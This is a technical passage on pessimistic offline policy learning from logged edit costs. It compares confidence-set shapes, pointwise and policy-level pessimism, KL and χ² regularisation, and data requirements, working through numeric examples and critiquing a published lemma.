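To find the highest cost in the set for a response with features φ, write the difference from f̂ as

φᵀ(θ − θ̂) = (Σ^(−1/2)φ)ᵀ (Σ^(1/2)(θ − θ̂)).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. The first vector has length √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), and the second has length at most √R. The highest plausible cost is therefore

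θ̂ᵀφ + √(R · φᵀΣ⁻¹φ),

and some θ on the edge of the ellipsoid attains it. The square root is the width of the set at that response, measured from f̂ upwards. When each response has its own feature, Σ simply counts the entries for each response, and the width reduces to the √(R/N) of the table.

The width grows where data are thin, as an example with two features shows. Suppose the cost of an email depends linearly on its length, and let z be the number of standard deviations by which its length differs from the average logged length. The features are 1 and z, so φᵀΣ⁻¹φ = (1 + z²)/n. With a thousand possible intercepts and a thousand possible slopes, R is again about 134. With 10,000 entries, the width is 0.12 for an email of average length, 0.26 at two standard deviations and 0.59 at five. The last figure applies even if the log contains no email that long, but it only accounts for uncertainty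 about the slope. If costs rise sharply beyond a certain length, the true cost function is not linear, and the ellipsoid does not account for the resulting error.

If the logged features never cover some direction, Σ has no inverse and the width in that direction is unlimited unless another constraint bounds it. Foster and Rakhlin restrict the weights to vectors of length at most 1. They can then add the identity matrix to Σ, which keeps every width finite but requires a slightly larger radius.

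They also give a radius for a continuous range of weights, which is 32(d log(1 + 2n) + log(1/δ)) + 6 for costs between −1 and 1. With ten features (d = 10) and 10,000 entries (n = 10,000), the radius is about 3,270, which corresponds to a typical disagreement of 0.57. For a list of a million candidates on the same scale, the typical disagreement would be 0.23.

Nonlinear classes can behave much worse. Foster and Rakhlin construct a class that contains the true function and, for each context, another function that differs from it only in that context. However small the radius, the confidence set contains every such function whose context has not yet appeared in the log, so no amount of data from other contexts narrows the set in a new one.

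### What the cost bound does

The radius scales with c_max², because costs with a wider range can be noisier. The bound c_max also limits the candidate cost functions. Where the log has no data, the highest plausible cost is the highest value the class allows, which can be as much as c_max.

Dividing edit distance by the length of the response does not bound the cost. For example, replacing a 50-token draft with an unrelated 200-token text gives a cost of 4. Costs above 1 also occur in practice. Misra and colleagues trained one model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the edits as preference pairs. On their summarisation task, with simulated users who acted on all their preferences, its average cost was 1.08, so some individual costs must have been above 1. The model that produced the log averaged 0.95 in the same test, so some logged costs were probably above 1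 too.

The log's owner can impose a bound in several ways:

- Truncate the cost, recording every value above 1 as 1.
- Limit the length of the edited text. If it can be at most four times as long as the draft, the cost cannot exceed 4.
- Divide by the longer of the two texts instead of by the draft. The Levenshtein distance never exceeds the longer length, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

The theory still holds after truncation, but the cost function measures something different. Suppose one draft always has a cost of 0.9, while another has a cost of 0 for eight users in ten and 5 for the other two. The second draft's average cost is 1.0, which is higher than the first's. Truncating costs at 1 lowers the second draft's average to 0.2, so it now ranks far better than the first. This ranking may be right if users find a complete rewrite equally annoying at any length, but it is wrong if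 long rewrites are the failures that matter most.

Declaring a bound of 1 without enforcing it is worse. Suppose users always replace a certain response at a cost of 3. No candidate can exceed 1, so the true cost function is not in F and realizability fails. Pessimism doesn't help, because no member of the set can assign this response a cost above 1. The radius is also too small, since costs between 0 and 3 require nine times the radius of costs between 0 and 1. The set could therefore exclude the true cost function even if F did contain it.

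If the bound is too high, the guarantee still holds, but more data is needed to narrow the set of plausible cost functions. The table is for a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and costs between 0 and c_max.

| c_max | Radius R | Typical disagreement at 10,000 entries | Entries needed for a disagreement of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 0.12 | 13,000 |
| 3 | 1,210 | 0.35 | 121,000 |
| 20 | 53,800 | 2.3 | 5.4 million |

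If nearly all drafts cost less than 1, a bound of 20 makes a log of 10,000 entries almost useless. With that bound, a plausible cost function can also assign a cost of 20 to any response the log does not cover, so the new policy will almost never choose such a response. A low bound with explicit truncation is usually better, unless very large edits are the main concern.

The radius also depends on whether costs can be negative. In their analysis, Misra and colleagues let candidate cost functions range from −c_max to c_max, although edit distances are never negative. This doubles the width of the interval and quadruples the radius. Restricting both costs and candidates to non-negative values avoids the increase.

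### Excess loss instead of distance

Foster and Rakhlin compare candidates with the observed costs instead of with f̂. Their set contains every candidate whose total squared error on the log exceeds that of f̂ by at most 8 log(|F|/δ). Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) point out in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* that the two definitions coincide when F consists of linear functions with unrestricted weights. The least-squares residuals are then uncorrelated with every feature, so a candidate's excess squared error equals its squared distance from f̂. In other classes the definitions can differ, which matters when the true cost function lies outside F.

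The earlier misspecified class contains g = (0.6, 0.4, 0.7) and h = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1), while the true costs are (0.5, 0.3, 0.8). Least squares eventually chooses h. With two candidates and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 29.5. The average squared distance between g and h is 0.017 per entry, so the distance-based set excludes g after about 1,700 entries. From then on, h is the only member, so the set contains no function that gives the worst email a cost above 0.1.

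However, the expected squared errors of g and h differ by only 0.0002, so the excess-loss set excludes g only after about 150,000 entries on average, although noise can shift that figure considerably. Until then, the highest plausible cost of the bulleted email is 0.7. Excess loss therefore gives some protection against a poorly chosen class, at least until the log has enough entries to distinguish g from h, both of which are wrong.

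### Boxes and other shapes

The ellipsoid limits the total disagreement over all directions, so a single rare response can account for a large share of it. One could instead limit each direction separately, which for the three emails means applying Hoeffding's inequality to each average cost. With 10,000 entries and δ = 0.05, the widths are then 0.02, 0.03 and 0.11, compared with 0.14, 0.22 and 0.82 in the earlier table. Using the constant 2 instead of 8 would halve the table's widths, but they would still be almost four times as large as those from the separate limits. The separate limits are useful even with 100 entries, when the ellipsoid has a radius of 134 and excludes nothing. If the averages for the formal and short emails are 0.5 and 0.3, their highest plausible costs are 0.69 and 0.59, while the bulleted email could still cost 1.

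Li and colleagues extend this idea to linear functions with a family of sets of the form

‖Σ_D^(1/2)(θ − θ̂)‖_p ≤ β/2, with β = d^(1/p) √(8 log(d/δ)/n),

where Σ_D is Σ/n. The choice p = 2 gives an ellipsoid, and letting p go to infinity gives a box that limits each rescaled coordinate separately. The factor d^(1/p) is √d for the ellipsoid and 1 for the box. The box therefore fits inside the ellipsoid and touches it only at the corners. With ten features, the ellipsoid extends about 3.2 times as far along each axis. Li and colleagues prove that the box gives the best guarantee in the family, up to logarithmic factors.

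The drawback of a box is that it depends on the choice of axes. If we replace the features with rotated combinations of themselves, we can describe the same cost functions and the ellipsoid stays the same, but the box changes. Li and colleagues show that such a rotation can change their measure of a problem's difficulty by a factor of up to √d. In their simulations with 100 features, the ellipsoid failed to take advantage of the easier problems in which the true weights lie along a single axis. A box is attractive for a writing assistant with a few meaningful features, but the features inside a neural network usually have no preferred axes, so the choice of box is arbitrary.

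### Using the size of the noise

A variance-weighted set divides each squared difference by the noise variance σ_i² at that entry, so disagreement on a low-noise entry counts more toward the radius. Cross-entropy similarly gives more weight to errors on low-noise costs.

Simply knowing that the variance is small helps less than one might expect. Suppose that every cost lies between 0 and 1 and has variance at most σ². Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's in the proof of validity gives

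D(f̂) ≤ (8σ² + 4/3) log(|F|/δ).

With σ² = 0.02, the constant is 1.49, slightly below the 2 obtained without knowing the variance. The term 4/3 comes from the range of the costs and remains even without noise. Pacchiano (2025), in *Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation*, identifies this dependence on the range as the reason standard least-squares methods cannot benefit from low-noise data. He divides the data into buckets according to how uncertain their values still are and runs a separate regression on each. The range term is also small in buckets where the candidates already nearly agree.

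Earlier methods required observing the variance of each cost or assuming a model of the whole noise distribution. Pacchiano assumes only that the class contains the true mean. His results bound the total loss during learning for systems that choose their own data. Applying the idea to a fixed log of user edits would require a separate analysis, but the potential gain is clear for an assistant whose drafts mostly need no changes.

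### Logs from a policy that kept changing

The proof of validity held the logged contexts and responses fixed and treated the noise as independent. This is justified when one policy produced the whole log, but not if the company retrained the assistant every month on the edits so far. The responses in March would then depend on the noise in February's costs, so conditioning on those responses would change the distribution of that noise.

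Foster and Rakhlin handle this case with Freedman's inequality, which resembles Bernstein's but only requires each noise term to have mean zero given everything before it. They prove that their excess-loss set, with radius 8 log(|F|/δ), contains the true function at every point in the process with probability at least 1 − δ.

Pacchiano gives a corresponding result for the distance-based set that Misra and colleagues use. After t rounds, the radius is of order B² log(t|F|/δ), where B is the bound on costs and candidates. The extra factor of t in the logarithm makes the set valid in all rounds at once. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and t = 10,000, it raises the logarithm from 16.8 to 26.0, which makes the set about 24 per cent wider if the constant stays the same.

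Even a team with a fixed policy needs this stronger form of validity if it recomputes the set every day and stops collecting data once the result looks good. A radius that is valid for one log of a length chosen in advance can fail with probability up to δ at each look, and the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of looks.

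## Choosing a policy against the worst plausible cost

Each function in the confidence set F̂ gives a policy a different expected cost. Under pessimism, the policy's score is the highest of these costs plus the KL penalty. There are two ways to take the maximum.

Pointwise pessimism takes it separately for each context and response. This produces a new cost function,

f̄(x,y) = max over f in F̂ of f(x,y),

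and the learner then proceeds as if f̄ were the true cost function. The chosen policy π̂ is therefore the Gibbs policy for f̄.

Policy-level pessimism considers one cost function at a time and uses whichever is worst for the policy as a whole. It chooses

π̂ = argmin over π of { max over f in F̂ of E_π[f(x,y)] + β KL(π‖π_ref) },

where E_π averages over contexts from ρ and responses from π. To fit the log, a function that gives one response a high cost may have to give another a low one. Policy-level pessimism takes this into account, while pointwise pessimism can assume the worst about both responses.

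Misra and colleagues use the pointwise rule. In their analysis, the policy step averages over a fresh set of prompts, which need no logged responses or costs.

Both rules come from work on tasks with many steps. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, work backwards from the last step. At each step they estimate the reward still to come from each action and subtract a penalty that, with high probability, is at least as large as the estimate's error. Algorithms that learn by trial and error often add a similar term as a bonus to encourage uncertain actions, and Jin and colleagues reverse its sign. For a single step with costs instead of rewards, their rule adds the penalty to f̂, which gives f̄ when the penalty is the width of the confidence set.

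Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that a penalty on every state and action can be large enough to rule out good policies. They instead collect all value functions consistent with the log into a set called a version space, and take the lowest value only at the starting state. A value function is consistent if its prediction at each step roughly equals the logged reward plus its own prediction for the next step. A one-step task has no next step, so the function only has to fit the logged costs well. Li and colleagues show that for linear functions the method is then exactly policy-level pessimism with the ellipsoid.

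### Why the loss depends only on the rival

The same short argument justifies both rules. Write U(π) for the pessimistic objective, which is the highest plausible cost of π under the chosen rule plus the KL penalty. Suppose that the true cost function c is in F̂. Then no policy's true objective J_β(π) can exceed U(π). Since π̂ has the smallest U, every rival policy π satisfies

J_β(π̂) ≤ U(π̂) ≤ U(π).

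Subtracting J_β(π) from both ends gives

J_β(π̂) − J_β(π) ≤ U(π) − J_β(π).

The rival's KL penalty cancels on the right, leaving the amount by which pessimism overstates the rival's expected cost. This amount is E_π[f̄ − c] for the pointwise rule and the maximum of E_π[f − c] over F̂ for the policy-level rule. If the cost of one good policy can be estimated accurately from the log, the chosen policy must be nearly as good, even if the log contains little information about the others.

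The plug-in policy, which treats f̂ as true, has no such protection and remains subject to the optimizer's curse. Jin and colleagues attribute the curse to a spurious correlation between the chosen policy and the errors in the estimate, which arises because both come from the same data. The rival policy does not depend on the data, so its error does not have this bias. Jin and colleagues call this error "intrinsic uncertainty" and prove that no algorithm can remove it.

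The loss is at most twice the average penalty under the optimal policy. The factor is two because the estimate may overstate that policy's cost by the full penalty, and the learner then adds the penalty to the estimate.

### A worked example with four responses

Suppose a single context has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, and F contains every assignment of costs between 0 and 1. The log has 1,000 entries. D appears twice in the log, and users happened to leave it untouched both times. The cost estimates for the other three responses are exact. The radius is R = 4 and the KL weight is β = 0.05.

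| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.098 | 0.002 |
| Log entries N | 600 | 300 | 98 | 2 |
| True cost c | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Estimated cost f̂ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Width √(4/N) | 0.082 | 0.115 | 0.202 | 1.414 |
| Pessimistic cost f̄ | 0.582 | 0.515 | 0.402 | 1 |

The pessimistic cost of D is 1, because costs are capped at 1. The true cost function is in the confidence set, because it differs from f̂ only on D and 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 is less than 4.

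A radius of 4 is far below the value given by the general formula, 8 log(|F|/δ), but it is generous for four separate averages. The average of N costs between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/(4N). If the averages were normally distributed, the probability that the sum of N(f̂ − c)² over the four responses exceeds 4 would be at most about 0.3 per cent. The normal approximation is poor for D, but D can add at most 2 to the sum.

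With β = 0.05, the Gibbs policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(−20 × cost) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the plug-in policy the products are

- A: 0.600 × exp(−10) = 0.000027
- B: 0.300 × exp(−8) = 0.000101
- C: 0.098 × exp(−4) = 0.001795
- D: 0.002 × exp(0) = 0.002000

The total is 0.003923, so D gets 51 per cent of the probability and C 46 per cent. The true expected cost is 0.007 × 0.5 + 0.026 × 0.4 + 0.458 × 0.2 + 0.510 × 0.8 = 0.51, which is worse than the reference policy's 0.44.

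For pointwise pessimism, the same calculation uses f̄:

- A: 0.600 × exp(−11.63) = 0.0000053
- B: 0.300 × exp(−10.31) = 0.0000100
- C: 0.098 × exp(−8.04) = 0.0000316
- D: 0.002 × exp(−20) = 0.000000000004

The total is 0.0000469. C now gets 67 per cent, D gets practically nothing, and the true expected cost falls to 0.28.

Policy-level pessimism needs the highest plausible cost of a whole policy. Maximising Σ_a π_a f_a over functions with Σ_a N_a(f_a − f̂_a)² ≤ R gives, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

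Σ_a π_a f̂_a + √(R · Σ_a π_a²/N_a),

as long as no cost reaches the cap. Adding the KL penalty and minimising numerically gives the fourth row of the next table. The last column adds the KL penalty to the true expected cost.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Expected true cost | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.098 | 0.002 | 0.441 | 0.441 |
| Plug-in | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.458 | 0.510 | 0.513 | 0.685 |
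| Pointwise pessimism | 0.113 | 0.213 | 0.673 | 0.000 | 0.277 | 0.328 |
| Policy-level pessimism | 0.184 | 0.350 | 0.448 | 0.018 | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| Gibbs policy for true costs | 0.014 | 0.052 | 0.933 | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.313 |

We can check the inequality by taking the last policy in the table as the rival. Pointwise pessimism overstates that policy's cost by 0.196, mostly because the width for C is 0.202, so the loss is at most 0.196. The actual loss is 0.328 − 0.313, or about 0.016. The bound is loose here because the estimate for C happened to be exact, which the learner cannot know.

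The policy-level rule has the higher true cost in this example, although its guarantee is stronger. Its pessimistic objective is 0.453, compared with 0.498 for the pointwise rule. No plausible cost function gives both C and D their highest costs at once, so the policy-level rule spreads its probability and gives D 1.8 per cent, nine times the reference probability. This raises the true cost because D is a poor response.

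### Where the two rules diverge

The gap between the rules can be much larger when a policy uses many responses. Take a policy that spreads its probability evenly over 100 responses, each with 100 log entries, and let R = 4. Pointwise pessimism raises the cost of each response by √(4/100) = 0.2, so the policy's expected cost also rises by 0.2. For the policy-level rule the increase is

√(4 × 100 × 0.01²/100) = 0.02.

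A single function that raises all 100 costs by 0.02 reaches the full radius, since 10,000 entries × 0.02² = 4. Raising them all by 0.2 would require a radius of 400. The pointwise margin is ten times as large because it applies the full radius to each response separately.

The 100 responses could also be one response in each of 100 equally common contexts, which is closer to a language model's situation because its prompts are nearly all different. But the policy-level margin then covers only the average over those contexts. If all of next month's requests come from one of them, the cost could be 0.2 above the estimate. Li and colleagues note that the rule of Jin and colleagues has an advantage here, because its guarantee holds for every distribution of contexts. A team that expects the mix of requests to change, or needs acceptable results for every kind of request, has a reason to use the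 larger margin.

The choice of radius can reverse the ranking in the four-response example. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) uses a pointwise penalty of √(4 log(2|S||A|/δ)/N), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of contexts and responses. With one context, four responses and δ = 0.05, this penalty equals the width for a radius R of about 20. At R = 20, the true expected cost is 0.42 for the pointwise rule and 0.39 for the policy-level rule. At R = 134, the radius for a million candidates, the costs are 0.46 and 0.42, respectively.

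At that last radius, pointwise pessimism does worse than the reference policy. A's pessimistic cost is 0.97 because A has the most log entries, while the pessimistic costs of B, C and D are all 1. The policy therefore moves towards A, even though A costs more than B or C. This supports Xie and colleagues' objection that too much pessimism can be as harmful as too little. The policy-level rule avoids the problem here because its margin is smallest for the reference policy, so a very large radius keeps it close to that policy.

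### Good responses that are rare

Pessimism rejects a response with two good outcomes whether users loved it or it was lucky, because the log is the same in both cases. If the true cost of D were 0, the plug-in policy would have an expected cost of 0.11, while the pointwise policy's would still be 0.28. Pessimism would then raise the expected cost by 0.17, whereas it lowers it by 0.24 when D's true cost is 0.8.

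Whether the trade is worthwhile on average depends on how common good responses are among the rare ones. Suppose that users always accept a good response, and that they rewrite a bad one completely four times in five and leave it untouched otherwise. Two untouched copies are then 25 times as likely for a good response as for a bad one. With the gains and losses above, the plug-in policy has the lower average cost if more than about 5 per cent of such rare responses are good. The share is probably higher among responses that the reference model has produced twice than among all possible texts, where it is surely far below 5 per cent. Pessimism limits the loss in the worst plausible case without using this kind of prior knowledge. A team with reliable knowledge of typical costs could do better on average by using that knowledge.

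More data eventually lowers the pessimistic cost of a good rare response enough for it to be chosen. If D really cost 0 and π_ref kept running, D's pessimistic cost would fall below C's after about 37,000 log entries, when D had appeared about 73 times. Deploying the pointwise policy instead would almost stop the collection of evidence about D, because that policy produces D less than once in ten million rounds. The policy-level policy would produce D about 18 times in a thousand rounds. A team that is able to run some experiments should therefore deliberately try uncertain responses in a small share of rounds.

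A response's rarity also matters less when entries for other responses help estimate its cost. If every function in F gave A and D the same cost, all 602 entries for the two would help estimate it, and D's width would be √(4/602) = 0.08 instead of more than 1. Xie and colleagues make the same point more generally for multi-step tasks, where poor coverage adds no error if all functions in the version space agree about the responses missing from the log. In the example, however, such a class would be wrong, since A costs 0.5 and D costs 0.8. The confidence set would then give D a narrow range of costs that are all too low.

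### A cost function outside the confidence set

The function f̄ usually lies outside the confidence set. In the four-response example, A, B and C each contribute 4 to its squared distance from f̂ on the log, and D contributes 2. The total is 14, well above the radius of 4.

This weakens the guarantee but doesn't invalidate it, since the guarantee requires only that f̄ be at least as high as c everywhere. It also complicates the proof, because Misra and colleagues have to bound the error of a function outside their cost class. To do this, they use the eluder dimension, a measure of how long functions that agree on past points can keep disagreeing on new ones.

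The pointwise rule can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose the log determines the average cost of responses X and Y accurately but not the difference between them, so the plausible costs are 0.5 + t for X and 0.5 − t for Y, with t anywhere from −0.3 to 0.3. A third response, Z, is known to cost 0.6. The pessimistic costs of X, Y and Z are then 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, so with a negligible KL penalty the pointwise rule always chooses Z. But a policy that gives X half the time and Y the other half has an average cost of 0.5, whatever t is. Policy-level pessimism finds this mixture because any plausible cost function that raises the cost of X lowers the cost of Y by the same amount.

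When F̂ is convex, meaning that any average of two of its members is also a member, the minimum and maximum in the policy-level rule can be swapped. The chosen policy is then the Gibbs policy for a single plausible function, the member of F̂ for which the lowest penalised cost over all policies is highest. In the four-response example, this function gives costs of 0.51, 0.45, 0.38 and 0.34. If F̂ is a finite list of candidates, the chosen policy may instead be the Gibbs policy for an average of several of them.

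### Is the KL penalty enough?

Both rules already include a KL penalty, which raises the question of whether a larger β could replace the confidence set. The table gives the true expected cost in the four-response example for several values of β, with R = 4.

| β | Plug-in | Pointwise pessimism | Policy-level pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
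| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

With a large β, the plug-in policy is slightly better than either pessimistic policy, because the KL penalty already keeps D rare and the extra caution about B and C only slows the improvement. But the plug-in policy's cost never falls below about 0.34. It reaches that minimum near β = 0.09, and finding this β requires knowing the true costs. Lowering β further moves probability to D faster than to C. With pointwise pessimism, lowering β is safe in this example and brings the cost close to 0.2, the cost of the best response.

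*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains the weakness in general. When a language model is trained on preferences, its quality can fall even as its estimated reward keeps rising. The paper attributes part of this overoptimization to the KL penalty, which grows more slowly than the uncertainty as the model moves away from π_ref.

To measure the uncertainty, write a policy's expected estimation error as an average over the reference policy's responses and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

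|E_π[f̂ − c]| = |E_ref[(π/π_ref)(f̂ − c)]| ≤ √(C^π · E_ref[(f̂ − c)²]), where C^π = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

The last factor is the expected squared error that least squares controls. The coverage coefficient C^π equals 1 for the reference policy. For a policy that always gives D, it is 1/0.002 = 500, so the error can be √500 ≈ 22 times as large as is typical under π_ref. The policy's KL divergence is only log 500 = 6.2, so at β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.31, too small to offset an underestimate of 0.8.

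Reversing the divergence does not solve the problem. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) uses KL(π_ref‖π), which penalises a policy for abandoning responses that π_ref gives, but it still subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the estimated rewards. Written in terms of costs, the minimiser is π(y) = β π_ref(y)/(cost(y) + λ), where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Without pessimism, at β = 0.05, this policy gives D 88 per cent of the time and has a true cost of 0.75. Using f̄ instead of f̂ reduces the true cost to 0.27.

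Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the χ²-divergence, which equals (C^π − 1)/2, where C^π is the coverage coefficient. If rewards range from 0 to R_max, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R_max/β) without the χ² term, but only by the order of 1 + R_max/β with it. For R_max = 1 and β = 0.05, these expressions are about 485 million and 21. In the four-response example, adding the χ² term with the same weight to the plug-in objective reduces D's share from 51 to 1.5 per cent and the true cost from 0.51 to 0.35.

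This result is close to that of policy-level pessimism because policy-level pessimism also penalizes the coverage coefficient when each response has its own cost and the counts in the log match their expected values, N_a = nπ_ref(a). The policy-level margin √(R Σ_a π_a²/N_a) then becomes √(R C^π/n), so the radius R and the length of the log n set the size of the penalty.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, their method's loss depends on how well the log covers the rival policy. For methods with only a KL penalty, known guarantees typically depend on the worst-covered policy the learner might choose. They also construct a case in which DPO, which uses the KL penalty, either overoptimises or is far too cautious at every β. Their main theorem concerns preferences, but they also analyse a version that suits logged costs, which fits a reward model and then optimises it with the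 χ² penalty.

The χ² penalty avoids the maximum over F̂, but its weight plays the same role as the radius. The ideal weight depends on the unknown coverage of the best policy, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the weight from the data. The penalty also depends only on the probabilities of responses, so, unlike a confidence set, it cannot distinguish between two equally rare responses when the cost class determines the cost of one of them accurately.

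## How much data the guarantee needs

The data requirement depends on how fast pessimism's overstatement of the rival's cost, which bounds the loss of the chosen policy π̂, shrinks as the log grows. From here on, let π* be the strongest rival, the Gibbs policy for the true costs. Misra and colleagues prove in their Theorem 7 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pointwise rule satisfies

J_β(π̂) − J_β(π*) ≤ a · c_max · [√(log(|Π|/δ)/n) + C̄ √(d_E log(n) log(|F|/δ)/n)],

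where a is a constant. The left-hand side is the excess regularised cost, which counts the KL penalty as well as the expected cost. Π is the set of policies among which the learner chooses, and d_E is the eluder dimension of the cost class, defined below. C̄ measures how well the log covers the optimal policy:

C̄² = E_ref[(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))²].

This is the coverage coefficient C^π for π = π*. Both terms shrink as 1/√n.

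### The proof

The term with |Π| arises because the learner trains the policy on a finite set of n fresh prompts. Misra and colleagues consider only policies whose pessimistic objective lies between −c_max and c_max in every context. The Gibbs policy for f̄ qualifies, since its objective is −β log Z(x). Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound then imply that, for every policy in Π, the average objective over the prompts is within order c_max √(log(|Π|/δ)/n) of its expectation. A learner who can compute the Gibbs policy for f̄ exactly doesn't need these prompts, and the term disappears.

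Apart from this term, the excess is at most E_π*[f̄ − c]. The Cauchy–Schwarz step already used for f̂ turns this into an error under π_ref, which the log can control:

E_π*[f̄ − c] ≤ C̄ √(E_ref[(f̄ − c)²]).

The rest of the proof shows that E_ref[(f̄ − c)²] is of order c_max² d_E log(n) log(|F|/δ)/n.

This argument only requires the log to cover π*, whereas a general bound for the plug-in policy requires it to cover every policy the learner might choose, because f̂ may underestimate the cost of any of them.

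### Covering the optimal policy

If π* always gives one response, and π_ref gives that response with probability p, then C̄² = 1/p. For the short email, with p = 0.28, C̄ is 1.89. With β = 0.1, π* gives the formal, short and bulleted emails probabilities of 0.253, 0.747 and 0.0004, so

C̄² = 0.253²/0.70 + 0.747²/0.28 + 0.0004²/0.02 = 2.08,

and C̄ = 1.44. The bulleted email contributes almost nothing because π* avoids it.

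The KL penalty limits how large C̄ can get. Suppose that β = 0.1, that one response costs 0 and all others cost 1, and that π_ref gives the good response once in 22,000 rounds. Then π* gives it half the time, and C̄² is about 5,500. If π_ref gives the good response once in 100 million rounds, π* gives it 0.02 per cent of the time, and C̄² falls to about 6. A small C̄ can therefore mean either that the log contains the best responses or that π* rarely gives them.

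The same argument works for any other comparison policy, including the reference policy, whose coefficient is 1. So π̂ is still guaranteed to be not much worse than the reference policy, even when the log covers π* poorly.

### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension limits how much error the pointwise maximum can add when f̄ lies outside F. Here a point is a pair of a context and a response. A point z is ε-dependent on earlier points if any two functions in F whose squared differences on those points add up to at most ε² also differ by at most ε at z. Otherwise z is ε-independent, so two functions in F can nearly agree on the earlier points and still differ by more than ε at z. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, every point is ε′-independent of the points before it. The theorem uses ε = c_max/n.

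If F gives every point its own separate cost, the dimension is the number of points, because a repeated point always depends on its first occurrence. For the three emails, the dimension is 3.

For a finite list of functions, the dimension is at most the number of pairs, |F|(|F| − 1)/2. Each pair can make at most one point independent, because once its two functions differ by more than ε at a point, they no longer nearly agree on the points so far. The proof needs only the |F| − 1 pairs that include c.

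For linear functions of d features, the dimension is of order d log(n). Each independent point has a feature vector in a direction that the earlier points have hardly measured, so adding it increases the determinant of the slightly regularised matrix Σ by at least half. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the determinant grows too slowly for this to happen many times. For 10 features and 10,000 entries, this argument gives a dimension of at most about 590.

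That limit is loose. The average of φᵀΣ⁻¹φ over the log is exactly d/n, so the squared width of the ellipsoid averages Rd/n. A single function in the set can reach an average squared distance of R/n from f̂, so taking the maximum separately at each point increases the average by a factor of d = 10. The eluder argument bounds this factor only by 590 × log(10,000), or about 5,400.

Rich classes can have a large eluder dimension even when log|F| is small. In Foster and Rakhlin's class, where each function other than c differs from c in a single context, a million contexts give a log|F| of 13.8 but an eluder dimension of a million. Neural network classes can contain many functions of this kind. A single neuron can output zero outside a small region of inputs, and the number of such regions that fit without overlapping grows exponentially with the number of features.

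### A lemma that is too general

The proof bounds the error of f̄ by counting the points where f̄ exceeds c by more than ε. At each of these points, some function in F̂ exceeds c by more than ε. Suppose that, for each function in F̂, the squared differences from c over these points add up to at most R′.

We now sort the counted points into K groups, placing each one in a group whose current members it is independent of. A group can hold at most d_E points, so if there are more than K·d_E points, one of them must depend on all K groups. For the function that exceeds c at that point, the squared differences from c must sum to more than ε² in every group, so Kε² < R′. There are therefore at most (1 + R′/ε²)d_E such points. If we rank the errors by size, this count implies that the t-th largest squared error is at most roughly R′d_E/t, and adding these up gives R′d_E log(n).

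Lemma 9 of Misra and colleagues is false as stated, because it bounds the count for an arbitrary sequence of points without requiring the functions in F̂ to be close to c on that sequence. Suppose F contains only c and g, which agree everywhere except at one point z, where c is 0 and g is 1. If π_ref never produces z, g fits every log as well as c does, so it stays in F̂ and f̄(z) = 1. On a sequence that repeats z 10,000 times, f̄ then exceeds c by more than 0.5 at every point. The eluder dimension is 1 and the radius for δ = 0.05 is about 29.5, so the lemma allows at most 1 + 4 × 29.5/0.25 = 473 such points.

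The lemma restates a result by Russo and Van Roy for a learner who adds each point to the data before seeing the next one. That learner would exclude g after enough visits to z, but a learner with a fixed log gets no data from points outside it. A true version of the lemma for arbitrary sequences would also be suspiciously strong, because it would bound the error of f̄ under any policy and the theorem would then need no coverage coefficient.

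The theorem still holds because its proof needs the count only for fresh samples from π_ref. In the proof of Lemma 12, Misra and colleagues introduce an imaginary second sample of n points from ρ and π_ref. Every member of F̂ has a small expected squared error under π_ref, so by Freedman's inequality, with high probability, all of them are also close to c on the new sample. The total squared difference is of order c_max² log(|F|/δ), which gives the missing R′. In the printed proof, they derive this bound but then cite the general lemma instead of using it. Repairing this step changes the constants but not the order of the result.

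The proof still has to relate the error on the second sample, which nobody needs to collect, to an expected error. Since f̄ depends only on the original log, it is fixed with respect to the second sample, so its average squared error there is close to E_ref[(f̄ − c)²].

### Policy-level pessimism without the eluder dimension

Under policy-level pessimism, the worst-case function is always a member of F̂, so the earlier error bound of 38 log(|F|/δ)/n for costs between 0 and 1 applies directly:

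J_β(π̂) − J_β(π*) ≤ max over f in F̂ of E_π*[f − c] ≤ C̄ √(38 log(|F|/δ)/n),

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Neither d_E nor log(n) appears. Training on a finite set of prompts adds a term of order √(log(|F||Π|/δ)/n), because the average over the prompts must now be accurate for every combination of a policy and a cost function.

For the three emails with β = 0.1, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.36 with 10,000 entries, 0.12 with 100,000 and 0.036 with a million. The regularised cost is 0.450 for the reference policy and 0.398 for π*, so the possible gain is only 0.052. The bound therefore guarantees an improvement over the reference policy only with about half a million entries or more. Its constants are loose, so far fewer entries may be enough in practice.

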